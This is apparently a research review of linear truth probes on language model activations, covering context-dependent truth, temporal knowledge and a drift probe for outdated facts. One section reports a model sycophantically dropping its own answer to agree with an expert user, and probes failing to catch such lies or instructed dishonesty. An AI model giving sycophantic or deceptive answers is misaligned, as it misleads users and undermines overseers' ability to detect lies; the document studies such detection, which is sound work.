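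They also tested context that a probe should ignore, by giving the model five worked examples before a multiple-choice question. The probes did nearly as well when three of the examples had wrong answers as when all five were right.

Tests like these need labels for a particular date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) picked out the questions whose answers change over time from five standard test sets, and used automated web searches to find the current answers. One set still gave China as the most populous country. By July 2025, the stored answers no longer matched the search results for 64% of the time-sensitive questions in BoolQ, a yes-no set, and 37% of those in each of TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. A manual check found that about one in ten search results was wrong. Bao and colleagues used both BoolQ and TriviaQA.

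BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and the passages seem to make models more likely to give the old, stored answers. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the current answer 2.7 percentage points more often than with the stored one. With them, it agreed with the stored answer 12.2 points more often. A probe that scores such an answer as true is correct about what the passage says, but not about what is true today. Anyone who tests probes on BoolQ therefore has to decide whether the labels should represent the passage or the current facts.

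### Truth in fiction and truth under English law

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested probes on five kinds of truth:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides."
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- Ethical: a judgement of whether an action is wrong.

On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted to any one kind of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of that kind. The probes also transferred well between kinds. For example, a probe fitted to definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

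The transfer to fiction matters most here, because "Peter Pan can fly" is true in the story although nobody can fly. If a probe fitted to real-world facts scores this sentence highly, it isn't simply measuring whether the sentence describes the real world. Legal claims also depend on where they are meant to hold, and people usually leave out "in England" just as they leave out "in the Peter Pan stories".

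The analogy fails because the fictional sentences identify their own setting. The name "Frodo" identifies the story, but nothing in "The legal drinking age is 18" identifies a country. The truth of the fictional sentences also didn't vary between fictional settings. The false ones, such as "Captain America's real name is Tony Stark", are wrong in the comics and everywhere else. A closer match would be "Sherlock Holmes lives in London", which is true in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories but false in the television series *Elementary*, where he lives in New York. To score that sentence correctly, a probe would need to respond to the story named earlier in the prompt.

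A simpler explanation for the transfer is that probes may be detecting familiar combinations. Frodo and the One Ring appear together in a great deal of text, as do Paris and France, so such a probe would do well on both. Familiarity does seem to affect how models treat fiction. In tests of 21 models, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treated some statements about known fiction or invented things as true and measured how this changed which other statements a classifier counted as true. Statements about invented things caused more of these changes than statements about known fiction.

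### Agreeing with the user

The probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* did far worse on sycophantic lying, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time. The researchers paired each switch with a case that used the same question and biography but had the expert favour the model's original answer. Probes fitted to the five kinds of truth distinguished the switches from their paired cases with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

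In both halves of each pair, the model's answer agrees with the user. A probe that gives high scores to whatever the prompt supports would score both halves about equally and have an AUROC near 0.5. That would explain the result, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. If this explanation is right, a New Yorker who writes "I'm a lawyer and I believe the drinking age is 18" could raise the probe's score for that false claim.

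The probes did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, again with an AUROC of about 0.55. In that test, a true statement counted as a lie because it broke the instruction. A probe that tracked literal truth would have scored near 0 and one that tracked obedience to the instruction would have scored near 1, so the result matches neither.

A probe fitted to all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so the activations contain the information needed to detect these lies. Part of the difficulty comes from the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot. On sycophantic answers from the 70-billion-parameter model, truth probes had an AUROC of 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it. Both figures come from the same fitting method, which differed slightly from the one that produced the 0.55.

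Long conversations can reverse a probe's scores. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to yes-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and tested it on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They told the model that it was "opposite day", so it should give the opposite of the real answer, and showed it two examples. The probe then scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones. The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they refitted it with opposite-day prompts added and labelled according to the real facts.

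The refitted probe still reversed in some conversations. In one, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the topic of the conversation flipped. When two speakers argued about whether they were conscious, the scores moved back and forth as the speaker changed. These reversals happened even though Gemma had not written the conversations. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

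*Not One Belief* (2026) tested a probe in shorter exchanges. The researchers fitted it to a model's first answers, then applied it unchanged after the user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept.

These conversations don't change which answer is true, but moving from Albany to London changes the drinking age that applies to someone. If a probe's score for the claim that the drinking age is 18 rises after a user mentions London, the probe may be tracking the law there or only what the conversation makes it natural to say. A prompt in which a user in Albany insists that the age there is 18 would distinguish between these explanations.

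### Instructions and harder claims

Adding even a neutral question to a prompt can change the truth direction a probe finds. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared plain statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, probes fitted to the two kinds of prompt found directions almost at right angles to each other in early and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe fitted to one kind of prompt can therefore fail on the other.

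Putting a question in the prompt sometimes made truth easier for a probe to detect. A probe fitted to sums with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, transferred poorly to plain statements about cities. With a question in the prompt, its average AUROC on them was 0.96. So if a probe fails to distinguish English from American rules in plain statements, a prompt that asks the model to check the statements is worth trying.

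Probes did worse on harder claims. In middle and later layers, probes fitted to sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" transferred well to negated sentences and to pairs of facts. They did much worse on sentences that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Training on easier lists of two cities didn't help much. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Performance began to deteriorate at lists of three. In arithmetic, probes fitted to calculations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on calculations with three.

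To check the drinking age in a named place, a model only has to recall a rule and make a comparison, so this is probably one of the easier tasks. Many legal claims take more steps. To judge "You can still appeal", a model may need to count the days since the judgment, recall which deadline applies to this kind of case and compare the two. A probe could fail on that claim even if the model knows every rule involved.

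These results come from models with two to nine billion parameters, and the harder sentences were also longer, which may account for some of the drop. The test statements came from researchers rather than from the models. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built true and false statements from two models' own answers and found that probes still generalised poorly to these statements (*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*).

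### A probe with a third answer

The "neither" label that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used might suit a claim that doesn't specify a place. Their probe has three classifiers, one each for true, false and neither, which read every token of a sentence instead of just the last. A further step combines their scores into calibrated probabilities, so the probe can return two labels when it is uncertain.

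Across 16 models and three sets of statements, this probe outperformed the usual two-way probes, which often labeled "neither" statements true or false with high confidence. The directions for "true" and "false" in the activations were closer to independent than to opposite.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's "neither" statements were about invented things, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No country or date makes that sentence true, so it resembles a fabricated claim. "The legal drinking age is 18", however, needs only a place to be true or false. They deliberately left out such context-dependent statements because they wanted every label to be unambiguous.

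Their probe would be easy to test on the drinking-age sentence. If "neither" means that a claim is unsettled, the probe should output "neither" when the prompt names no place, "true" after "I live in London", and "false" after "I live in Albany". If "neither" means only that the subject was absent from the model's training data, the probe should never output it for this sentence.

### Truth, common belief and other people's beliefs

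Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes failed on negated sentences, and they also argued that truth is hard to isolate from properties that correlate with it. According to Schouten and colleagues, one property the pair gave as an example was whether people commonly believe a sentence. Simple, uncontroversial statements can't be used to distinguish common belief from truth.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues found a related problem with probes fitted without labels, such as contrast-consistent search. They proved that for any such probe, there is another with exactly the same loss that measures something arbitrary, so a low loss doesn't show that a probe has found truth. In their experiments, these methods also missed the truth when another feature was more prominent in the activations. That feature could be what a person mentioned in the text would say.

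Both objections apply to claims that depend on place. If most text about drinking ages is American, a probe that tracks common belief would give "21" a high score wherever the user lives. If the prompt quotes an American bartender, a probe that tracks the bartender's opinion would do the same.

Bao and colleagues partly answer the first objection, arguing that the trouble with negation came from the models, not the probes. They fitted probes to affirmative sentences on six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. "Success" meant only an AUROC above 0.5, so the results show a trend with model size but not that the problem is solved. Probes fitted to a model with random weights had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained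 model, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned.

A model could learn common belief just as well as truth. A probe that handles negation correctly could be detecting either one, because people who believe that Paris is in France also reject the claim that it isn't. Bao and colleagues concede that probes probably capture an overlap between accepted belief and fact.

Schouten and colleagues kept named people out of their data to reduce the risk that other people's beliefs would affect the results. They also describe work by Zhu and colleagues (2024) that studied such beliefs directly, using stories whose main character may be mistaken. Linear probes could accurately read both whether a claim was true in the story and whether the character believed it. This is encouraging for separating outdated or misplaced claims from claims that are true here and now, because it shows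 that activations can contain two different verdicts on one claim. But the story supplied everything the model needed to reach both verdicts, whereas for a claim about the law, the model would have to recall what each place's law says.

### The same sentence in two places

None of these experiments keeps a sentence fixed and changes only the place where it has to be true. Marks and Tegmark changed the sentence when they replaced Chicago with Toronto to make it true, so the activations could differ simply because the sentences name different cities. A brief literature search in December 2026 found no published experiment that keeps the sentence fixed and changes only the country or state, but the search did not cover software versions.

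A minimal version needs two sentences, "The legal drinking age is 18" and "The legal drinking age is 21", and two contexts, "I have moved from Albany to London" and "I have moved from London to Albany". The context must come before the sentence. Both contexts contain the same words, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting "London" in the prompt. The table shows the results to expect from probes that track different properties.

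| What the score follows | 18, now in London | 18, now in Albany | 21, now in London | 21, now in Albany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law where the user lives | High | Low | Low | High |
| American law | Low | Low | High | High |
| English law | High | High | Low | Low |
| The law of any place mentioned | High | High | High | High |

One number separates the first row from the others. If s is the probe's score before the sigmoid, let

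D = [s(18, London) − s(18, Albany)] − [s(21, London) − s(21, Albany)].

D is positive if the probe matches the age to the place. It is zero for the other three rows, and for any score that just adds a number for the age to a number for the place. If the four scores, in the order of the table, are 1.2, −0.8, −0.5 and 0.9, then D is 2.0 − (−1.4) = 3.4.

The results for scrambled premises show why D needs a baseline. An experimenter should also calculate D for contexts that have no bearing on the law, such as "I have moved from the first floor to the third" and the reverse, to see how large it gets by chance. Some prompts should name the current home first ("I live in Albany, having moved from London"), in case the probe follows the last place mentioned. Others should use "I don't live in London", since the picture probes handled negation badly.

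The experiment would need many rules besides drinking ages. It should start with well-known differences, such as which side of the road people drive on, and keep only those the model gets right for both places when asked directly. Otherwise a low D might just mean that the model doesn't know the rule. Claims about software would also work, such as "3 / 2 evaluates to 1", which is true in Python 2 and false in Python 3.

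Another check is to compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe identified questions about events after a model's training cutoff with 98.2% accuracy, but classifiers using only the text reached 94.0% to 95.2%. The year in the question was nearly always enough to tell. In the drinking-age experiment, a classifier that only counts words can't distinguish the two contexts. One that uses word order could memorise each place's rules, so the final test should use new places.

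The experimenter should try two probes. The first is an ordinary truth probe, fitted to statements that are true or false everywhere and then left unchanged. The second is fitted to claims that depend on place. If only the second gives a positive D in new places, the activations encode whether the rule matches the place, but the ordinary truth direction doesn't reflect it.

A positive D would rule out that the probe is detecting what most people in the training data believe, because that doesn't change when the user moves. The probe could still be detecting what people in each place believe, since most people in England know that the drinking age there is 18. To separate local law from local belief, the test should include some rules that residents often get wrong. For example, many people in England think that couples who live together for long enough acquire a "common-law marriage". English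 law doesn't recognise this, but Colorado recognises marriages without a ceremony if a couple agree to be married and live as spouses. A probe that follows the law should score "A couple can be legally married without a ceremony" low for England, even though many people there believe it.

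## What activations reveal about time

Suppose a football club has sacked its coach, but a language model still names him as coach. The model's activations might show that coaching jobs often change hands, that he was the coach in a year the prompt mentions, or that the model learned about him late in its training. Researchers have found evidence of all three signals. None of them shows that he has lost the job, though each is easy to mistake for a sign that he has.

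Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022) gave an early account of the problem in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. Alaska will probably have the same capital in twenty years, but nobody can predict its governor, so they argued that a model should be much less confident about the governor. They also described an "averaging" effect. If some documents say that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and others say the Lakers, a model may end up with low confidence in both answers, because training usually ignores the documents' dates. To measure such problems, they built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries, each tied to a year from 2010 to 2020. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019.

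### Whether a fact is of a kind that changes

*MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau et al., 2024) tests whether activations distinguish mutable facts, such as who coaches a team, from immutable ones, such as where someone was born. Of the 35 relations, or types of fact, that its dataset takes from Wikidata, 12 have one unchanging answer, 10 have several unchanging answers (such as the countries that border Chile), and 13 change over time. The second group is a control. Mutable facts also have several answers in the training text, so without this group a probe could succeed by detecting only that a question has more than one answer.

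The researchers gave six models with about seven billion parameters each statements such as "The head coach of Rafael Nadal is Carlos Moyá" and saved the last layer's activation at the last token. They trained linear probes on three mutable relations (head coach, head of government and work location) and three immutable ones, then tested the probes on relations they had not seen. Most probes had an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.89 when the immutable facts had one answer, and 0.74 to 0.88 when they had several.

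A classifier given only the wording of the sentence templates scored 0.64 and 0.60 on the same two tasks, so the probes were using more than the wording. The people and organisations in the mutable facts tended to be more obscure, so Fierro and colleagues also checked whether the probes were just detecting how well known a subject is. They grouped the test statements by the number of Wikipedia pages about the subject. In one of the more obscure groups, labelling every fact mutable would have been right less than half the time, while the probes were right about 85% to 95% of the time.

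A further control measured how easily a probe could learn the labels by counting the bits needed to send them to someone who already has the activations. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that a probe trained on the labels sent so far gives to the correct one. A 50% guess takes 1 bit, and a confident correct prediction with p = 0.9 takes about 0.15. For LLaMA, sending 6,230 labels took 610 bits, compared with 4,880 when the researchers assigned "mutable" and "immutable" to whole relations at random. The contrast was weaker elsewhere. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, random labels took only 901 bits in the task with several answers, against 453 for the real ones. A probe can evidently learn to recognise individual relations quite easily, so the tests on unseen relations are better evidence.

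These controls don't account for the type of answer. Two of the three mutable relations used in training have people as answers, while the three immutable relations with one answer have places or languages. By my count of the test relations, a detector that classified a fact as mutable whenever its answer was a person would be right on about 70% of them. That is too low to fully explain the probes' accuracy, but answer type could explain part of it.

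Even a perfect probe of this kind would not detect outdated claims, because its labels describe relations and not individual facts. When a fact had several answers over the years, Fierro and colleagues picked one at random, so a statement naming a coach who left long ago and one naming his successor both counted as mutable. The labels are also generalisations, so "headquarters location" counts as immutable even though companies sometimes move. Elbadry and colleagues instead trained their drift probe on whether each fact had changed.

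Whether a fact is mutable seems to affect how models treat new information. Fierro and colleagues told each model to "imagine" that a fact it knew well had a different answer, then asked about it. Llama-2 gave the new answer for 73% of the mutable facts and 57% of the immutable facts with one answer. Most of the other models showed a similar difference, but the original LLaMA accepted changes to immutable facts more often than to mutable ones.

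### Recall for a stated year

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads that matter when a prompt names a year, as in "In 2004, the president of South Korea was".

They began by finding circuits, which are the parts of a model's network that contribute most to a particular answer. For each connection e, they estimated how much removing it would reduce the log probability of the right answer o for subject s, relation r and year T:

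S(e, T) = log p(o | s, r, T) − log p without e (o | s, r, T)

They kept the connections that scored above 0.1. For example, if removing a connection would lower the probability of the right answer from 40% to 30%, its score is log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29, so it stays in the circuit.

The dated circuits covered eight subjects in 1999, 2004 and 2009: the teams of two footballers, the presidents of two countries, the chief executives of two companies and the defence budgets of two countries. The undated circuits covered unchanging facts, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh or the number of sides a shape has. In Llama-2-7B, two heads appeared in almost every dated circuit but in none of the undated ones. Park and colleagues called these Temporal Heads, and found one in Qwen1.5-7B and one in Phi-3-mini.

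The researchers set the output of these heads to zero to see what the heads contribute. The table's figures for dated and undated facts are the average probability of the right answer, in percent. The last column is a score for word overlap between the model's answers and the right answers to TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Dated facts | Undated facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
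| Llama-2-7B | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

Disabling the heads hurt recall of dated facts more in all three models, but the effect varied widely by category. Phi-3-mini's large drop comes almost entirely from defence budgets, where the probability of the right answer fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. Without that category, its average would have fallen only from 29.1% to 28.4%. In Llama-2, the probability fell from 23.1% to 9.4% for the most popular film in a given country and year, but only from 80.7% to 75.6% for presidents. The heads help the models recall facts for a stated year, but much of that recall remains when the heads are disabled.

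Park and colleagues also changed answers by adding to a head's values. They took the values from prompts about a year that the model answered correctly, averaged them, and added the result to the same head's values in a prompt that it answered wrongly:

new value = old value + λ × average value from the correct prompts

They tried λ = 1, 3 and 6. In one example, Llama-2 had answered that Vladimir Putin was Russia's president in 2009, and after the change it correctly named Dmitry Medvedev. They tried the change on each head in Llama-2, and the one that corrected the most answers was a Temporal Head. The same was true in Qwen1.5-7B, but the method had little effect in Phi-3-mini.

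Other parts of a model also help it use a stated year. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied four models with seven or eight billion parameters, using TempLAMA questions that the models answered correctly. They compared pairs of prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". When they copied the activation at the end of the subject's name from the first prompt into the second, the first year's answer became more likely and the second year's less likely. The likelihood of answers for other years hardly changed.

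The activation for "Ronaldo" seems to favour the club he played for in 2010, instead of just carrying a general marker for that year. Adding such a marker, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. A probe for a single "2010" direction shared by all subjects would therefore miss most of the effect.

The models also used a more direct route, from the year to the last token of the prompt. Each route alone pushed the models toward the right answer over an answer for another year. The sum of the two effects was within about 7% of the effect with both routes open. The route through the subject's name contributed more for questions about political offices, and the direct route contributed more for questions about sports teams.

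Niwa and colleagues also selected heads whose attention to the subject changed more with the year than with the relation. Removing the information that these heads carried from the subject to the last token changed only 2% to 5% of the models' top predictions, while doing the same to comparable, randomly chosen heads changed 8% to 12%. This is a reason to doubt that one or two heads could reveal which year a claim belongs to, though it isn't a direct test of Temporal Heads, because Niwa and colleagues selected heads differently and didn't disable them completely.

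Both experiments measure how a model answers when the prompt states a year. A model can recall that the legal drinking age in New York was 18 in 1980 without representing that the age has since changed, so accurate recall for 1980 does not indicate that "18" is out of date. These mechanisms use the stated year. Without one, the answer may depend on which year the model treats as the present.

### The year a model takes to be the present

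Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that a model can give different answers about the present year depending on how an experimenter asks. In one method, they gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the present and future forms are more likely is the model's tense-based current year. Across 13 base models, this year differed from the year of the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years.

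The other method is to ask the model for the current year. Base models gave inconsistent answers, but after training on example conversations, two OLMo 2 models consistently answered 2023, the most common year in those conversations.

The researchers then tried to change both years by telling a model "The current year is" followed by a target year. They tested 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that they had trained with such an instruction. It stated the target year 94.6% of the time, but its tense-based year matched the target only 1.7% of the time. When told that the year was 2058, it repeated 2058 but switched tenses at 2030. Larger models did not reliably solve the problem. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B always stated the target year, but matched their tenses to it 53% and 1% of the time, respectively.

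These two kinds of "current year" also seem to work differently inside the model. In OLMo2-7B, a single direction in the activations at the year's last token influenced the verb tense. Replacing the value along that direction with the value from another year could change the tense. No similarly consistent mechanism was found for stating the current year. Editing a model's weights to change one of the two years left the other nearly the same.

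A chatbot given today's date in its instructions may be able to repeat the date without using it elsewhere, much as Perry's professor knew when his meeting started but stayed in his office. A model that ignores the date when choosing verb tense might still use it when answering a question about an office-holder. An experimenter can check this by changing the date in the prompt and asking about a term of office with a known end date.

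A model can also have the current year roughly right and still give outdated facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 models for the latest entry in 18 series, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models' tenses implied that the present was 2023 or 2024, close to their December 2023 cutoff. They gave the answer that was current at the cutoff for only 4% of the prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. After training on example conversations, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%.

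In 2023, *Does It Know?* introduced an early test for events after a model's training cutoff. Its small dataset, TYMES, contains true and falsified facts from news articles, each with a date, so an experimenter can select facts from after any model's cutoff. The paper introduced the dataset to test a version of contrast-consistent search that classifies statements as true, false or uncertain.

"Uncertain" is a sensible label for a news event that a model could not have learned about, but a model may show no uncertainty about an outdated claim. TYMES tests whether a probe detects the limits of a model's knowledge. A test for outdated claims also needs facts that the model learned before they changed.

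### When the model learned something

*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) tests whether activations record when a model learned something. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B (trained the finished model further) on questions and answers about 16,000 historical figures, such as when they were born and what they did. They replaced every name with a nonsense alias such as "sjdhf" so the model could not rely on what it already knew. To control the order of learning, they split the figures into six groups and trained the model on one group after another.

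They then asked a new type of question about each alias, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and averaged the activations for each of the six groups. They took the difference between the first and sixth groups' averages, averaged it over several runs and prompts, and used the result as a direction. Along this direction, the six groups lay roughly on a straight line, in the order of training.

Choosing the direction this way largely guarantees that the first and last groups are far apart, but it doesn't determine the order of the four groups between them. The order was correct in all four training runs that the researchers plotted. A direction based only on the fifth and sixth groups also put the earlier groups in the right order, which is stronger evidence that the activations reflect the sequence.

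A linear probe could tell aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases the probe had not been trained on. It was less accurate at telling neighbouring groups apart, especially early ones. In a simpler experiment with two stages, the researchers fine-tuned the model to say which stage an alias came from, and it was right about 80% of the time on new aliases. The model could therefore learn to use this information, although the experiment doesn't show that it normally does.

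The probe's accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when the researchers shuffled its labels, used a model without the fine-tuning, or mixed all six groups together from the start. They also checked whether the probe was detecting confidence, since a model might be surer about what it learned last. In the two-stage experiment, they trained the probe on examples chosen so that both stages had similar distributions of several output measures, including how widely the model spread its probability. At most token positions, this probe did about as well as one trained on a random sample of the same size. It did noticeably worse at two of the last ten positions, so confidence may contribute to the signal but does not explain all of it.

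The signal only approximately tracks when the model learned something. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the recent end of the line. Giving a group 15 passes through its data instead of five also pushed it towards that end. A group's position therefore depends on how recently and how much the model trained on it. Some trace of the original order remained even after 30 more passes through all the groups mixed together, since a probe could still tell the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy.

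None of this indicates whether a fact is still true. The experiment used permanent facts, such as the century in which someone was born, so the probe could not have learned to detect facts that were no longer true.

Suppose a company trains a model on current New York law, which sets the drinking age at 21, and then, at the very end, on a history book that gives the drinking age in 1980 as 18. Even if the model had already seen the old rule much earlier in training, the history book could make that rule look recently learned. A detector that treated "recently learned" as "currently true" would then prefer 18 to 21.

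This example goes beyond the experiment in one respect, because both rules are about the same subject, whereas each alias belonged to one group. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest studying how contradictory statements from different training stages appear in the activations. An experimenter could invent a state and train a model on one drinking age for it, later on another, and finally on a history of the first rule. If the first rule moved to the recent end while the model still gave the second as current law, the experiment would have separated how recently the model was trained on a rule from whether it treats that rule as current.

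The order in which a model learns facts may also have little to do with their dates in ordinary training, because companies usually shuffle documents from different years. The order could become more informative if a company updated a model each month with the latest news. Even then, a new article about a former president would refresh what the model had learned about him, although he is no longer in office.

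### Old functions that work and new ones that don't

Software is convenient for separating these signals because release notes record when developers introduced and removed a function. Python's "len", which counts the items in a list, has worked since the early 1990s. OpenAI's Python library added the function "ChatCompletion.create" in March 2023 and removed it that November. A model that treats newer functions as more current could wrongly judge "len" outdated and "ChatCompletion.create" current.

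Recent studies of this problem look at the code that models write. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) asks models to use updated functions and supplies the new documentation. In one condition, the models also check their own code for outdated usage. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) tries to remove a model's knowledge of deprecated functions through further training. A brief literature search in December 2026 found no published probe that detects deprecated functions from activations, but the search was too limited to rule one out.

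A probe for outdated claims would need separate labels for "deprecated" and "removed". Developers deprecate a function when they advise people to stop using it, but it may keep working for years, so "This function runs in version 2" can be true of a function deprecated in version 2. The test set should include both working and removed functions in each age group, old and new, all from similar libraries. The probe should separate working functions from removed ones within each group.

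### Two coaches and three signals

The same comparison works for football coaches. Suppose one club appointed its coach in 2005 and still employs him, while another appointed a coach in 2024 and sacked him in 2025. Suppose the model learned about the first coach early in training and has seen little about him since, but learned about the second late. The table gives the results to expect from each signal.

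| Signal | What it measures | Appointed in 2005, still coach | Appointed in 2024, sacked in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of fact | Whether facts of this type tend to change | Mutable | Mutable |
| Recall for a stated year | Whether the model uses the year in the prompt to choose an answer | Can be strong for any year since 2005 | Can be strong for 2024, although he has since left |
| Order of learning | How recently and how much the model trained on the subject | Near the early end, although the fact still holds | Near the recent end, although the fact has lapsed |

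## A probe trained to detect facts that have changed

Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the answer to a question changed after the model's training cutoff, which is a more direct target than any of these three signals. Their drift probe performs well, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.93 on six models. But its scores for such changes are mostly forecasts, and detecting that an answer has changed is different from detecting that the model has given an outdated one.

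### The drift label and five kinds of answer

The dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts from Wikidata. The facts cover four relations: head of government, head coach, chair and owner. A fact can appear in several questions about different years, such as "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?"

Under the labelling rule in the paper's appendix, a question has drifted for a model if its correct answer became true after that model's training cutoff. Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023. The researchers give training cutoffs of September 2022 for Llama-2-7B and September 2023 for Mistral-7B, so the question about Pennsylvania's governor in 2024 has drifted for Llama-2-7B but not for Mistral-7B. The label doesn't depend on what the model answers.

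The researchers then sorted the answers into five main categories. The table illustrates them with invented answers to the Pennsylvania question. Shapiro's predecessors were Tom Wolf (2015 to 2023) and Tom Corbett (2011 to 2015). The last two columns give the number of real answers in each category for two of the models.

| Category | Example | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | Mistral-7B answers "Josh Shapiro" | 279 | 763 |
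| Anachronism | Mistral-7B answers "Tom Wolf" | 130 | 545 |
| Obsolete-current | Llama-2-7B answers "Tom Wolf" | 165 | 56 |
| Stale recall | Llama-2-7B answers "Tom Corbett" | 190 | 71 |
| Confabulation | Llama-2-7B names someone who never governed the state | 864 | 135 |

Most of the remaining answers are other wrong answers to questions that had not drifted: 1,611 for Llama-2-7B and 1,907 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers used these in training but did not analyse them separately.

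"Tom Wolf" is an outdated answer as Pennsylvania's governor in 2024, whichever model gives it. But the drift label is positive for Llama-2-7B and negative for Mistral-7B, because Mistral's training text should already have covered Shapiro's first months in office. A drift probe that reproduced its labels perfectly would therefore miss Mistral's mistake. Such mistakes could be common, since Gemma-2-9B gave 545 anachronisms and only 127 answers in the obsolete-current and stale-recall categories combined. However, some anachronisms name a person who took office after the year in question, so they are too new rather than outdated.

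The term "stale recall" can also mislead, because it covers only answers that were already out of date at the cutoff, such as "Tom Corbett". People who worry about outdated models are usually thinking of answers that were right at the cutoff and became wrong later, which count as obsolete-current.

### How well the probe predicts drift

The drift probe is linear, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero. Elbadry and colleagues chose its layer and the strength of the penalty using only the training facts. They kept all questions about a fact in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a probe could learn from a training question about Pennsylvania in 2023 that the governor had changed, and reuse that on a test question about 2024.

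The test also covered only years after the model's cutoff. No question about 2010 can have drifted for Llama-2-7B, so a probe tested on all years could do well just by reading the year. In an earlier version of the paper, AUROCs ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 without this restriction and from 0.83 to 0.95 with it, and the best layer in Gemma-2-9B moved from the 10th to the 33rd. That version used the layer that scored best on the restricted questions, which probably explains why its restricted AUROCs are slightly higher than the current 0.80 to 0.93.

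The year can still help a probe after the restriction, because more facts will have changed by 2025 than by 2023. To check this, the researchers removed the time markers from the test questions and left the probe unchanged. Its average AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.881, so most of its performance did not depend on the markers. Rewording the questions also made little difference. The largest change across 16 combinations of model and wording was 0.063.

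The probe had an AUROC of 0.821 on relations absent from its training data, so it had learned more than how often coaches or owners change. Some of this performance could come from a general signal for mutable facts, which Fierro and colleagues found also carries over to new relations.

Elbadry and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99 for separating outdated answers from fabricated ones. No other published result comes closer to distinguishing claims that were once true from claims that never were. But the outdated answers are stale recalls, which exclude answers that were right at the cutoff. Stale recalls were also rare, with Qwen-2.5-7B giving only 18 across all 3,511 questions.

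Familiarity might also account for part of this result. A model is more likely to name a real former governor of Pennsylvania than a real former mayor of a small town, and may make up a name for the mayor. A probe that detected how well the model knows the subject would then separate many outdated answers from fabricated ones without detecting that anything was out of date. Comparing outdated and fabricated answers about equally well-known subjects could test this.

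### What the probe could forecast from

One possible basis is how often a fact changed before the cutoff, which is all that the researchers' rate-of-change formula, s = 1 − exp[−ρ(t − τ)], takes into account. In the twenty years before Llama-2-7B's cutoff, the governor of Pennsylvania changed in 2003, 2011 and 2015, so ρ, the number of changes per year, is 3/20, or 0.15. For the question about 2024, with the cutoff rounded to 2022,

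s = 1 − e^(−0.15 × 2) = 1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.26.

This is a low score for a change that was almost certain. Wolf was near the end of his second term, and Pennsylvania's constitution bars a third consecutive one. A model trained on news from the summer of 2022 could have learned that he would leave office in January, and a probe could use that knowledge without any information from 2023.

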